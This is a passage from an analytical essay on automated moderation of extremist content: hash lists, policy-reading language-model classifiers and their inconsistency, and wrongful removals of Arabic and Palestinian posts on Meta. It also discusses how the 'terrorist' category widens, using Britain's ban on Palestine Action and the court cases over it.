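Hash matching avoids most of this process because a platform does not have to train a model to recognise a known file. It relies on a decision someone has already made about the file. Tech Against Terrorism maintains a hash list covering 213,512 pieces of content, based on an archive of 53,990 files. It uses both people and machine-learning classifiers to check that the hashes are accurate, so a classifier's error could in principle end up in a hash list too.

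The earlier decision concerned one use of a file, but a teacher or reporter may later share the same file for another purpose. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that context often determines whether terrorist material breaks a platform's rules or the law. It gives this as one reason why lists of terrorist material are much smaller than lists of child sexual abuse material, which often contain millions of hashes. An abuse image is illegal almost regardless of why someone shares it, so the earlier decision usually still applies. But a match with a militant group's video is better treated as a reason to review the new post.

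People can also deliberately misuse perceptual hashes. Macdonald and colleagues describe a "poisoning" attack in which someone creates an image with the same hash as, for example, a company's logo. If a reviewer adds that image to the database, platforms that use the database will block the logo.

### Models that read the policy

Some language models classify content by following a written policy in their instructions, so they do not need labelled examples of each rule. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two models it had trained to do this, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. They return a decision and their reasoning.

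This approach still uses human judgement in training. OpenAI developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, rewarding the model for matching human experts' decisions about how policies applied. The model is supposed to learn how to apply policies in general instead of learning one policy from its examples.

Other companies have since released similar models, but the older approach is still used. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its own model with gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, a model from the French company Mistral that also takes a written policy. *Iris Content Guard*'s model takes no policy when in use because its developers built 14 categories into it during training.

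The best argument for written policies is that people can read and criticise them. Nobody can inspect a conventional classifier's millions of parameters and find where praise becomes glorification. A company could add the sentence "Admiration for a prisoner's endurance is not glorification" to a written policy and test the result the same day. A lawyer could compare the policy with the statute, and a user could cite the sentence in an appeal.

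There is good evidence that the details of a policy affect what models do. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of categories roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the human labels. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67 percent of violations, against 12 percent for Bluesky's own system. But only 55 percent of Gemini's flags were correct, while all of Bluesky's were. The human annotators found violations in only 27 of these posts, so the percentages are rough.

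The public can read a written definition only if the company publishes it. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers in this study substituted rules from Hive, a company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* points out that some moderators may prefer to keep their prompts secret because they worry that users will find ways around them.

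### Do different models apply the same policy in the same way?

Majumdar and colleagues gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the same full policy. The models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and higher on the other posts. Human annotators in Riabi and colleagues' study agreed much less on radical content, but the two studies used different categories, and many of those given to the models, such as nudity, are easier to recognise.

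When the two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. On posts that one labeled rude and the other acceptable, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged independently which model had made the better decision, and their agreement was only 0.27. At least some of the inconsistency therefore comes from the policy, which can reasonably be read in more than one way. The researchers also asked both models for supporting passages, and about 40 percent of the policy's 177 rules never appeared in the answers. Some of those rules may not have been relevant, but a sentence that a company adds to its policy may also have no influence on decisions.

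Models designed to follow written policies can also misapply them. Given Bluesky's policy, Shieldstral flagged 34 percent of the random posts, although human annotators thought that fewer than 3 percent broke the rules.

A harder test is whether a model changes its decision when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same images under different policies, so an image could be allowed under one and banned under another. Gemini 3 Flash was right 74 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 68 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57 percent, compared with 89 percent for people. On a separate score for handling these reversals, the three models got 50.6, 45.5 and 18.8 out of 100. They often recognised risky content but failed to allow it when the policy did.

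More capable models have come out since, and the test covered subjects such as nudity and weapons rather than extremism specifically. Song and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on pairs of policies that required opposite decisions about the same image, and that model scored 72.1, so the weakness seems at least partly fixable. It still matters for extremism, because a platform that narrows its rule from "praise" to "incitement" needs the model to stop flagging posts that still look alarming.

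Nikolaev and Mattheis provide the most direct evidence on extremism. They had four models apply three definitions to their 200,000 documents. The first is the British government's 2024 definition. The second, from the researcher J. M. Berger, is the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. The third, from Alex Schmid, lists traits such as intolerance, authoritarianism and opposition to democracy. The table gives the number of documents each model classed as extremist.

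| Model | British definition | Schmid's definition | Berger's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 195 | 205 | 301 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 | 329 | 367 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 | 680 | 373 |
| Llama 3.3 | 587 | 1,058 | 1,356 |

Under the British definition, the number of documents classified as extremist varied threefold depending on the model. Changing the definition usually made less difference than changing the model. Llama 3.3 was unreliable, because it flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than when it could choose any of the three definitions. Without Llama, the counts under the British definition still ranged from 195 to 519.

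A second check by GPT-4o mini reduced that range to between 150 and 221, excluding Llama. This suggests that the models agreed fairly well on a core of cases and differed mainly in how many doubtful ones they added. For each definition, Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read ten documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had classed as extremist. Five of the ten were extremist under the British definition, three under Schmid's and two under Berger's. The others included news reports, hate speech without an extremist narrative, and political discussions from outside Europe and North America that were impossible to judge without local knowledge. Ten documents per definition are too few to rank the definitions, and these were not the strongest models available, but the result shows that two models can agree and still be wrong.

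Research on hate speech has produced similar results. *xList-Hate* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same content. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models different political personas and found some disagreement on 84 to 96 percent of items in one dataset. This figure exaggerates how divided the results were, because one dissenting persona was enough to count. But personas with the same ideology agreed with each other more than with the rest, so telling a model what viewpoint to take can affect its decisions even when the moderation task is unchanged.

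The company's policy is also only one of several sets of instructions the model may receive. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* describes a "prompt stack", in which the model's developer can add instructions that take priority over the platform's. A platform that rents a model from another company may therefore be unable to see everything that influences the model's decisions. *Policy-as-Prompt* cites research in which formatting changes, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points or altering capitalization and spacing, also affected models' performance.

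*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes to avoid this sensitivity by using precedents instead of a written policy. Software compares each new post with stored cases, and every case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. To change the policy, the company relabels the cases. This could make decisions easier to explain, because a user could see which earlier cases counted against her. But annotators would still have to label the precedents, and they would still disagree about some of them.

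Scale also limits the use of written policies. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that running such a model on every post would be difficult. OpenAI sometimes uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its policy-reading model examines. If a platform did the same, the policy-reading model could clear a post that the first classifier wrongly selected, but it would never examine a violation that the first classifier missed.

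Written policies still make a definition easier to challenge, because they provide a text to dispute. But the text does not fully reveal the definition, since the same policy can produce three times as many flags with a different model. A platform could partly address this by publishing the policy, the model's name and version, and its decisions on a fixed set of difficult posts, and by repeating the test whenever the policy or model changed. People would still have to decide the right answers for those posts, and two researchers who had worked on the same study often could not agree on Bluesky's disputed cases.

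## Whose speech is removed by mistake, and what is missed

Researchers can disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, so nobody can count a platform's mistakes exactly. The results of any study of wrongful removal therefore depend on how the researchers found the posts and who judged them. Most of the published research concerns Syrians, Palestinians and other Arabic speakers, and much of it describes rules and systems that Meta has since changed.

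### Syrian war footage

Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the war in Syria, counted at least 206,077 videos of rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019. York cites this count in her Verfassungsblog article as an example of what policies against extremism can destroy. The policies probably explain many of the losses, but the count doesn't distinguish these from videos lost because users deleted them or closed their accounts. It also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because it starts in 2011 and Google only announced in 2017 that it would train software to find terrorist material.

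Experts told FRA that removals had hampered people who document abuses and whose material could help bring war criminals to justice. An appeal is little help if the person who filmed a video has died or lost access to the account.

Some of this harm is avoidable, because a platform can hide a video from the public and still keep a copy. In 2022, the consultancy BSR recommended that Meta find a way to store removed posts that victims might need in later proceedings, even where no law requires it.

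### The leaked figure on Arabic posts

Critics of Facebook still quote a figure of 77 percent from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed in 2021, but accounts differ on what it measures. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* traces it to a December 2020 document, which stated that the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77 percent of the time. An Associated Press story, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), attributes the 77 percent to human moderators. In 2026 EFF wrote that the algorithms had incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time.

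The 77 percent figure most plausibly means that 77 of every 100 flagged posts were innocent, a precision of 23 percent. It can't mean that Facebook deleted 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts, because little Arabic would then have been left on the site. Flagged posts are also not necessarily deleted, and even a fairly good classifier produces many false alarms when the material it looks for is rare. Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance. Without the method used to calculate it, the figure is better evidence that Facebook's own staff were worried than of the actual error rate.

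The documents are more useful for explaining why mistakes happened. Locally recruited staff in Casablanca did most of the Arabic review. According to one internal study, Arabic is a family of languages, many of them mutually incomprehensible, and errors with posts from outside North Africa were "virtually guaranteed".

Reviewers also made mistakes with North African dialects. In 2020 Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, found that he could not broadcast live on Facebook because the company had decided that one of his posts promoted terrorism. The 2017 post, written in Egyptian Arabic, criticized a conservative Muslim cleric. An algorithm had flagged it and human reviewers had agreed. An internal investigation later found that staff who reviewed a set of his posts had wrongly acted against them 90 percent of the time, and Facebook restored the posts. His case suggests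 that human review may not correct a machine's mistakes, especially if the reviewers struggle with the same dialects.

### Three studies of posts about Israel and Palestine

In May 2021 Israel and Hamas fought for eleven days after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem. Many users accused Facebook and Instagram of suppressing Palestinian posts. Meta commissioned a review from BSR on the Oversight Board's recommendation. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the crisis, and examined internal data and individual cases.

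BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta's software was also significantly more likely to detect potential violations in Arabic before anyone reported them. BSR attributed this largely to rules that reflect American terrorist designations and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

Meta also missed praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis, and it wrongly removed some Israeli posts. It appears to have missed more violations in Hebrew, partly because it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days, staff reported up to ten times the usual number of cases.

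BSR found no intentional bias, but it found several instances of what it called unintentional bias, in which apparently neutral rules and practices affected some groups differently. In one case, a contractor's employee was working from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, so Instagram hid it from search results. People were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier.

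BSR did not publish its underlying numbers, because the data did not meet the standard for formal disclosure. Nobody knew how many posts in either language actually broke the rules, which complicates the comparison between Arabic and Hebrew. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians had more reason than Israelis to mention a banned group when they discussed local politics. Even a system that handled both languages equally well might therefore have made more mistakes with Palestinian posts.

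During the next war, in October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked social media users in English, Arabic and Hebrew to send examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 submissions and excluded posts that might incite violence, discrimination or hostility, along with cases they could not substantiate. In its December report, it counted 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram, of which 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. In more than 300 cases, users provided evidence that they had been unable to appeal.

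The ratio of 1,049 to one is not an estimate of how Meta treated the two sides, as Human Rights Watch warns, because the cases came mainly from people who saw its request and chose to answer. Human Rights Watch also judged each post by international human rights standards, so some removals may have been correct under Meta's rules. The study does show that the problem was not confined to a few users or countries, because the posts came from more than 60 countries.

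Most of the removed posts were in English, so a weak Arabic classifier can't be the main reason they were taken down. Human Rights Watch blamed Meta's broad rule on dangerous organisations, inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts, apparent deference to requests from governments, including Israel's, and heavy reliance on automation.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) comes closer to checking Meta's decisions against its own rules. It draws on 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted, most of them about Israel and Palestine. Ten Arab annotators judged each post without knowing that it came from Facebook or had been deleted. In 59 percent of the judgements, the annotators found no violation of Facebook's standards. At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53 percent of the posts, while at least seven found one in 33 percent.

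This sample isn't representative either. One of the researchers recruited users through his own Facebook account during a campaign against the company, and 93 percent of those who submitted posts called Facebook "highly biased". Only 4 percent of the posts came from people in Palestine. About 300 submissions described an appeal, and only 16 of those appeals succeeded. By contrast, WIRED reports that nearly half of the advertisers who appealed the loss of their accounts turned out to be right. People whose posts Facebook had already restored had less reason to take part in the study.

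The annotators also worked from short summaries of the rules that named no banned groups. They saw nothing wrong with a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, but a moderator with Meta's list might reasonably have classed it as praise for a terrorist. Magdy and colleagues conclude that Facebook misapplied its standards to most of these posts, but for posts about Hamas, the study is stronger evidence that many Arabic speakers understand the rule differently from the company.

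The annotators' other answers make simple partisanship a less likely explanation. They largely agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including posts attacking Jews. They judged that a post broke the rules in 41 percent of cases but wanted it removed in only 29 percent, so they sometimes applied a rule they disagreed with.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" is the clearest case of a rule causing unnecessary removals. The word has several meanings, and English speakers often translate it as "martyr". Meta assumed that anyone who used it for a person on its list of dangerous individuals was praising that person, and removed the post. The word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. Meta acknowledged that it might be removing far too much when it asked the Oversight Board (2023) for advice.

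The Oversight Board postponed its answer after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to make sure that its recommendations suited the new conflict. In March 2024, it concluded in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* that Meta's rule restricted free expression substantially and disproportionately. It advised Meta to stop treating the use of “shaheed” for these individuals as a violation in itself, and to remove such posts only in limited circumstances, such as when they also contained a signal of violence.

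Meta's presumption also ruled out the usual exceptions. A reporter who quoted a family calling their dead son a shaheed could have had her post removed if the son had belonged to a banned group, even if the post criticised the group. Better software would not have helped her, because a filter that detected this use of the word perfectly would have removed her post every time, and its precision under Meta's rule would have been 100 percent.

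Meta first responded, in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), that it was assessing whether the main recommendation was feasible. Magdy and colleagues report that Meta lifted the ban in July 2024, except for posts that broke its rules in some other way.

CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), a statement from a group that monitors antisemitism online, warned that the looser rule could spread violent and pro-terrorist content. CyberWell thought Meta was already failing to enforce its rules against glorification, and urged it to spend more on enforcing them. The concern is reasonable, because people do use "shaheed" to celebrate attackers. But the Board's approach still lets Meta remove such posts when there is other evidence of glorification, and it leaves up posts that use the word to mourn or report a death.

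### Jihadist and far-right material

FRA's 2026 study suggests that these problems extend beyond one company or conflict. It found that European authorities and platforms concentrate on jihadist material, and that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal. FRA based these conclusions on interviews, not measured error rates.

The experts' explanation is plausible. Official lists contain far more jihadist groups than far-right ones, and the UN list that platforms used for their shared database was especially narrow. A refugee from Afghanistan who writes about home may have to mention the Taliban, and software that looks for the name will flag her post. The post may then go to a contractor who has 10 to 20 seconds to judge it, does not know the dialect and has a quota for how many cases to pass on to a specialist. Some companies provide detailed guidance only in English.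 One interviewee said that moderators under this pressure choose "Remove" because it is safer.

Delay can do as much damage as a wrong decision. An interviewee with moderation experience said that during high-risk events such as public protests, a platform may remove everything its tools flag as suspicious and review it afterwards, which can take 24 hours. By then an announcement about the protest is useless. Some experts added that certain companies automatically close appeals that nobody has looked at within, for example, 48 hours, and leave the posts down.

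Interviewees also described people in migrant communities who avoid some subjects, change the spelling of words or stay away from solidarity campaigns because they fear looking like supporters of terrorism. Researchers can't count the posts that people decide not to write, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Far-right content often gets less scrutiny than jihadist content. FRA notes that European authorities regard jihadist terrorism as a key security threat, which justifies some of the difference. But its interviewees saw a possible imbalance, and officials had trouble applying the EU regulation to right-wing material. FRA also cites Tech Against Terrorism figures showing that platforms remove a smaller share of reported terrorist content when it is right-wing than when it is jihadist. These figures are more direct evidence than interviewees' impressions, but they don't prove political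 favouritism. Right-wing extremists often have no formal group, so a moderator who relies on a list of names will find fewer clear violations.

FRA recommends that governments regularly check their removal orders and referrals for signs of discrimination. That would be fairly easy for orders, since only a few thousand have been issued in the EU. Platforms make far more decisions under their own rules, and they don't publish a breakdown of them by language.

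### Telling the causes apart

Critics often use "bias" for three different problems: a biased definition, a model that handles a language poorly, and uneven enforcement. Each needs a different remedy, so it matters which one caused a removal.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased definition | Meta's old rule on "shaheed" | Reviewers apply the rule correctly but remove much more legitimate speech from one group |
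| Poor model for a language | A classifier that misreads Palestinian Arabic | Posts with the same meaning get different scores in different dialects |
| Uneven enforcement | A hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew | Equally clear violations come down more often in one language |

An audit could test all three. Auditors would take a random sample of posts in Hebrew and several Arabic dialects, including posts the platform had left up. Native speakers who knew the conflict would judge each post under both the platform's rule and a narrower standard, such as incitement to violence. If the platform had removed many posts that broke its rule but did not incite violence, the auditors would examine the definition. If it had removed posts its rule allowed, they would compare error rates across dialects to see whether the model was at fault. Violations that stayed up in one language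 but not another would point to uneven enforcement.

Magdy and colleagues similarly asked annotators both whether a post broke the rules and whether it should be removed. But their data included only deleted posts, so they could not tell whether Facebook was more lenient with other users.

In some individual cases, it is easier to tell whether the definition or its application was at fault. York recounts that in 2017 an Emirati journalist posted a satirical picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah with a rainbow Pride flag over it. Facebook's rules allowed satire, but the company removed the picture because it showed a designated terrorist. The definition was adequate in that case, but the person or system applying it did not recognize the satire.

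The causes can also reinforce one another. BSR pointed out that classifiers learn from human reviewers' decisions, so an Arabic classifier probably reproduces the mistakes of reviewers who didn't understand Palestinian posts. Engineers might then blame the software's handling of Arabic for errors that began with a staffing decision.

### What filters stop and what they miss

The case for automated removal is strongest when many people upload copies of the same video of an atrocity. Facebook caught many copies of the Christchurch attack video on the first day and blocked about four in five of them before anyone could see them. Some of the people uploading the video may have been reporters, but delaying their work by an hour does little harm compared with letting a video of a massacre spread.

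Companies' broader claims are less informative. According to EFF, Mark Zuckerberg told US senators in 2018 that artificial intelligence had flagged 99 percent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, before any human saw it. That figure covers only removed content, so it doesn't show how much Facebook missed. If Facebook removed 100 of 1,000 terrorist posts, and software had flagged 99 of those 100, the company could report the same 99 percent while 900 posts stayed up. The figure also doesn't show how many of the removals were mistakes.

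Outsiders repeatedly found material that the filters had missed. According to Just Security, a researcher named Feinberg anonymously reported to Facebook dozens of pages supporting Islamic State in December 2017 and January 2018, and Facebook removed 56 percent of them. VICE's *Facebook and YouTube Are Failing to Detect Terrorist Content in Arabic* described links to terrorist documents that users had shared 184 times on Facebook, including one from a public page with more than 137,000 followers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *AI falling short in moderating extremist content on Facebook* (2022) summarises its research into networks supporting Islamic State and the Somali group al-Shabaab. Members of these networks had learned how to get around Facebook's software.

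These investigators looked for failures, so their results don't measure what share of terrorist content Facebook missed. But they suggest that removing too much wasn't the company's only problem. The leaked documents describe the same language gaps causing both kinds of mistake. Facebook removed harmless posts by Arabic speakers, while moderators in India never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech because the company lacked staff who understood Hindi and Bengali and filters that worked in those languages. MPR News adds that Facebook had no list of Afghan slurs to build a filter from.

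A company that only changes its threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Better training data and reviewers who know the dialect can reduce both, but they cost more.

### What Meta has changed

Meta has acted on many of the criticisms from 2021. By September 2023 it had introduced a Hebrew classifier, which the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh (2023) welcomed along with a planned overhaul of the rules on dangerous organisations. In October 2024, however, civil society groups called the company's response insufficient in a joint letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), and complained that it was still removing too many posts about Palestine.

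A month later Meta launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect, which addresses a problem that both the leaked documents and BSR had identified. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) wrote that it expected the system to reduce errors, but gave no error rates from before or after the launch. It counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it had completed by the time BSR's report came out.

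In January 2025 Meta also largely stopped using automated detection for less serious violations and began relying on user reports instead. It kept automated detection for terrorism and other severe violations. Filters are therefore less likely to remove an insult, but they still screen a Palestinian's post that mentions Hamas. Zuckerberg promised at the same time that filters would need higher confidence before removing a post, which could reduce mistaken removals of posts like this if Meta applies the change to terrorism too.

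There is little evidence so far that it has. EFF wrote in 2026 that researchers in the region still reported overzealous moderation and that ways of getting a decision corrected had "all but collapsed". This is testimony, not measurement, and it covers more than terrorism. Meta could provide better evidence, but it said in its final update that it had abandoned work on tracking how much of the hateful content on its platforms targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, because changes across its policies had to take priority.

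## How the category spreads from violence to political dissent

Meta could prevent many wrongful removals of Arabic posts by hiring reviewers who know the dialect. Better reviewers would not help someone whose post is removed for supporting a protest group that her government has just listed as terrorist, because the filter would have applied the new list correctly.

Definitional drift occurs when a category expands to cases that lack the feature that first justified it. Critics of automated moderation fear that categories meant for bombers will expand to cover political opponents. Britain's ban on the protest group Palestine Action is the best-documented recent test of this fear, because three levels of court have heard the case and two have published detailed but conflicting judgments.

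### Drift and justified updates

Some widening is sensible, such as GIFCT's exception for the Christchurch gunman's video. He had murdered people for a political cause, and GIFCT's members were already blocking Islamic State's videos because it did the same. It would have been drift if they had then blocked videos of peaceful rallies against immigration because the gunman also opposed immigration.

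A useful test for adding a group to the category is whether it shares the feature that first justified exceptional treatment. The test is less reliable when people disagree about what that feature was. Mexican cartels kill and terrorise people, but mostly for money. Listing them as terrorists is justified if the defining feature is organised terror, but it stretches the category if a political purpose is essential.

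People also disagree about whether sabotage is terrorism. Some think terrorism deserves special laws because terrorists attack people, which someone who wrecks an empty factory does not do. Others think what matters is the use of serious crime to coerce a government or the public, whatever the target. Britain's Terrorism Act has covered serious property damage since 2000, so a ban on saboteurs can fit the text and still surprise people who thought the law was for bombers. The category can therefore change in practice while the definition stays the same, if officials begin to use a part of it that they had rarely used.

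A listing also affects speech. Suppose one man smashes machines at an arms factory, a second says he was right to do it, a third says the government should not have banned the saboteur's group, and a fourth says arms sales should stop. Only the saboteur has damaged anything. Violent groups need recruiters and money, so there are good reasons to restrict some speech about them. But those reasons hardly apply to the man who opposes the ban, and the man who opposes arms sales shares only a goal with the saboteur.

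### The argument for expecting drift

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. The terms are vague, or ministers decide whom they cover.
2. Governments gain from putting their opponents in the category.
3. Automated moderation applies each widening at once and also catches similar speech.
4. Corrections come late.

If all four are true, the category will tend to spread from violence to dissent, and each step will be hard to reverse. Vague terms and the temptation to misuse them are old problems in criminal law, to which platforms add speed and reach.

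The American law professor Danielle Citron made an influential version of this argument in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018). European officials had pressed technology companies to act against hate speech and extremist material, and had threatened legislation if they didn't. In response, the companies changed their own rules, which apply worldwide. Citron warned of "censorship creep", in which measures adopted for one kind of material spread to others. Because terms such as "extremist" are ambiguous, officials could stretch them to cover political dissent. She recommended clearer definitions, more transparency, stronger accountability and an ombudsman to oversee the process, but did not conclude that companies should refuse to cooperate.

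Europe has since replaced some of this informal pressure with law, but this only partly addresses the problem because authorities still rely mostly on informal referrals. The EU's regulation on terrorist content defines what it covers, exempts journalism and debate, and provides a right to challenge orders.

Company rules can also become narrower, so expansion is not inevitable. Meta stopped banning all praise of listed groups in 2023 and relaxed its rule on the word "shaheed" in 2024. These changes affected what users may say about a listed group, but they did not stop governments from listing more groups.

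A more general objection is that any power can be abused, and that the possibility of abuse does not show it will happen. This objection is fair, so the argument needs evidence from actual cases.

### How Britain banned Palestine Action

Huda Ammori and another activist founded Palestine Action in 2020. It mainly targeted the British subsidiary of Elbit Systems, Israel's largest military manufacturer, but also banks, insurers and landlords that it thought were helping the company. Activists sprayed paint, damaged buildings and destroyed equipment. The police counted 385 such actions.

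Government analysts assessed three of the 385 actions as terrorism because of serious property damage, according to the High Court's judgment in *R (Ammori) v SSHD* (2026). The three took place at defence companies' sites in Glasgow in 2022 and in Kent and Bristol in 2024. The analysts reported that activists in Bristol carried sledgehammers, axes and whips, and that two police officers and a security guard were hurt. One officer suffered a serious back injury from a sledgehammer.

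Officials had been considering a ban since late 2024. On 20 June 2025, three activists broke into the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton and damaged two military planes with spray paint. That same day, the Home Secretary confirmed her decision to ban the group. She told Parliament that the ban would not affect peaceful pro-Palestinian protest. The Commons approved the order two days after she formally presented it, and the Lords approved it the next day. The order, which also banned two other organisations, took effect on 5 July.

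From that date it was a crime to belong to Palestine Action, invite support for it, or display something that aroused reasonable suspicion of supporting it. Large protests followed, and police arrested more than 2,000 people, most of whom had held signs reading "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action". By June 2026, prosecutors had more than 700 cases waiting (*Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead*, The Jewish Chronicle, 2026).

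### The offence of expressing support

Section 12 of the Terrorism Act also makes it a crime to express an opinion that supports a banned organisation while being reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it. In *R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court explained what prosecutors must prove. The two defendants were accused of supporting Hamas. One had called the attacks of 7 October 2023 "a victory" in a speech in Brighton the next day. The other had stood outside Downing Street with a placard about Hamas.

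The words, as people would reasonably have understood them at the time, must support the organisation itself, and the speaker must know that they do. Sharing one of the group's aims is not enough, so a person can call for a Palestinian state without supporting Hamas. The speaker must also be aware that the words might encourage the people addressed to support the organisation, and it must be unreasonable to take that risk. Only people the speaker meant to address count. The Daily Mail later published edited footage of the Brighton speech, but the speaker had not directed her words at its viewers.

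Not knowing that a group is banned is no defence. The justices considered this fair because anyone can check the published list.

The justices unanimously held that the offence is compatible with freedom of expression. Tomkins (2026), in *On ABJ*, was unsurprised, because appeal courts had already upheld related offences. The justices added that a trial court need not ask separately whether a particular conviction would restrict free expression too much. They upheld the offence partly because it covers only groups that the government and Parliament have accepted are engaged in terrorism.

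Under that reasoning, if ministers wrongly list a group, a defendant who praised it cannot ask the trial judge to weigh her free speech against the government's reasons. Somebody has to challenge the listing itself, as Ammori did.

### Why the High Court ruled against the ban

In its judgment of 13 February 2026, the High Court did not accept Ammori's description of her group, Palestine Action. The judges found the claim that it was non-violent unsustainable. They also rejected comparisons with Gandhi and the American civil rights movement, because people engaged in civil disobedience act openly, show restraint and accept the legal consequences. Palestine Action had published a manual that told readers to form secret cells, avoid detection and break things. Ammori did not dispute in these proceedings that the group met the legal test for being "concerned in terrorism".

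But the Home Secretary can choose whether to ban a group that meets that test. Her published policy lists factors she will consider, such as the scale of the group's activities and the threat it poses. The judges concluded that this policy was meant to limit her power to ban. The Home Secretary had relied heavily on the advantages of a ban, including new offences that police could use against supporters. The judges reasoned that these advantages exist for every group she could ban, so they cannot explain why she should ban this one.

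Amnesty International (2026), which had intervened in the case, called a ban "the nuclear option" and objected to its use merely to help the police.

The High Court also found the ban disproportionate. It considered only the three actions that amounted to terrorism. Prosecutors could already charge the people responsible with ordinary crimes, including aggravated burglary, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In the judges' view, the group's terrorism had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" that would justify a ban.

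The judges worried less than many campaigners about the ban's wider effects on speech. They gave little weight to the mass arrests, because people holding the signs knew or should have known they were showing support. They expected journalists, academics and others to censor themselves to some extent, but did not think the ban would generally affect support for the Palestinian cause. They also rejected Ammori's claims that the offences were too uncertain and that the ban was discriminatory.

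The ban stayed in force after the ruling. The High Court's summary of the judgment, *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), warned that expressing support for the group remained an offence. On 25 February the judges quashed the ban but suspended that decision while the government appealed, according to the order in *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). For four months, police could arrest people for supporting a group whose ban the court had found unlawful.

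One argument for the suspension was that if the ban had lapsed in February and returned in June, people would have had to keep track of when they could legally praise the group. But the suspension also meant that the ruling changed nothing for anyone who wanted to speak.

### Why the Court of Appeal restored it

On 15 June 2026, five Court of Appeal judges reversed the decision. The court held in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) that the Home Secretary's policy was not meant to limit what she could consider, so she could weigh the practical benefits of a ban and everything the group did, not just its terrorism.

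The Court of Appeal weighed the restrictions on speech and assembly against a five-year campaign that experts thought was escalating, whereas the High Court had weighed them against three incidents. It also criticised the High Court for focusing too much on the past, because a ban is meant to prevent future attacks. Government analysts had predicted that the group would commit another act of terrorism within a year.

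The appeal judges did not think ordinary prosecutions were an adequate substitute for a ban. Prosecutions usually come after the damage, and they remove individuals while the organisation continues to recruit and raise money. A ban lets the police act against the whole network. This is a strong argument for banning a group that works through secret cells, but it would also support banning almost any criminal organisation with a political cause.

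The Court of Appeal accepted much of the case against the ban. It recognised that many law-abiding people might keep quiet about Palestine for fear that someone would mistake their views for support for the group. It agreed that it was unusual to ban an organisation whose main objective was to damage property, and said that the Home Secretary's decision "may have been borderline". But the judges thought that she was better placed than a court to assess the risk to national security, and that even a borderline decision was hers to make.

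Green's Prospect column *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* described the result as broad ministerial powers on top of an already broad law. That description of the ruling seems right, and it supports the critics' premise that ministers decide whom the category covers. The power still has limits, because the Court of Appeal examined the evidence afresh, including secret material, and the Home Secretary had to justify the restriction on people's rights.

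Ammori then appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026. She argued that only one percent of the group's activities could count as terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). A government lawyer replied that Palestine Action was not a "non-violent protest group", as reported in Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). The justices reserved their judgment.

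### Is the ban an example of drift?

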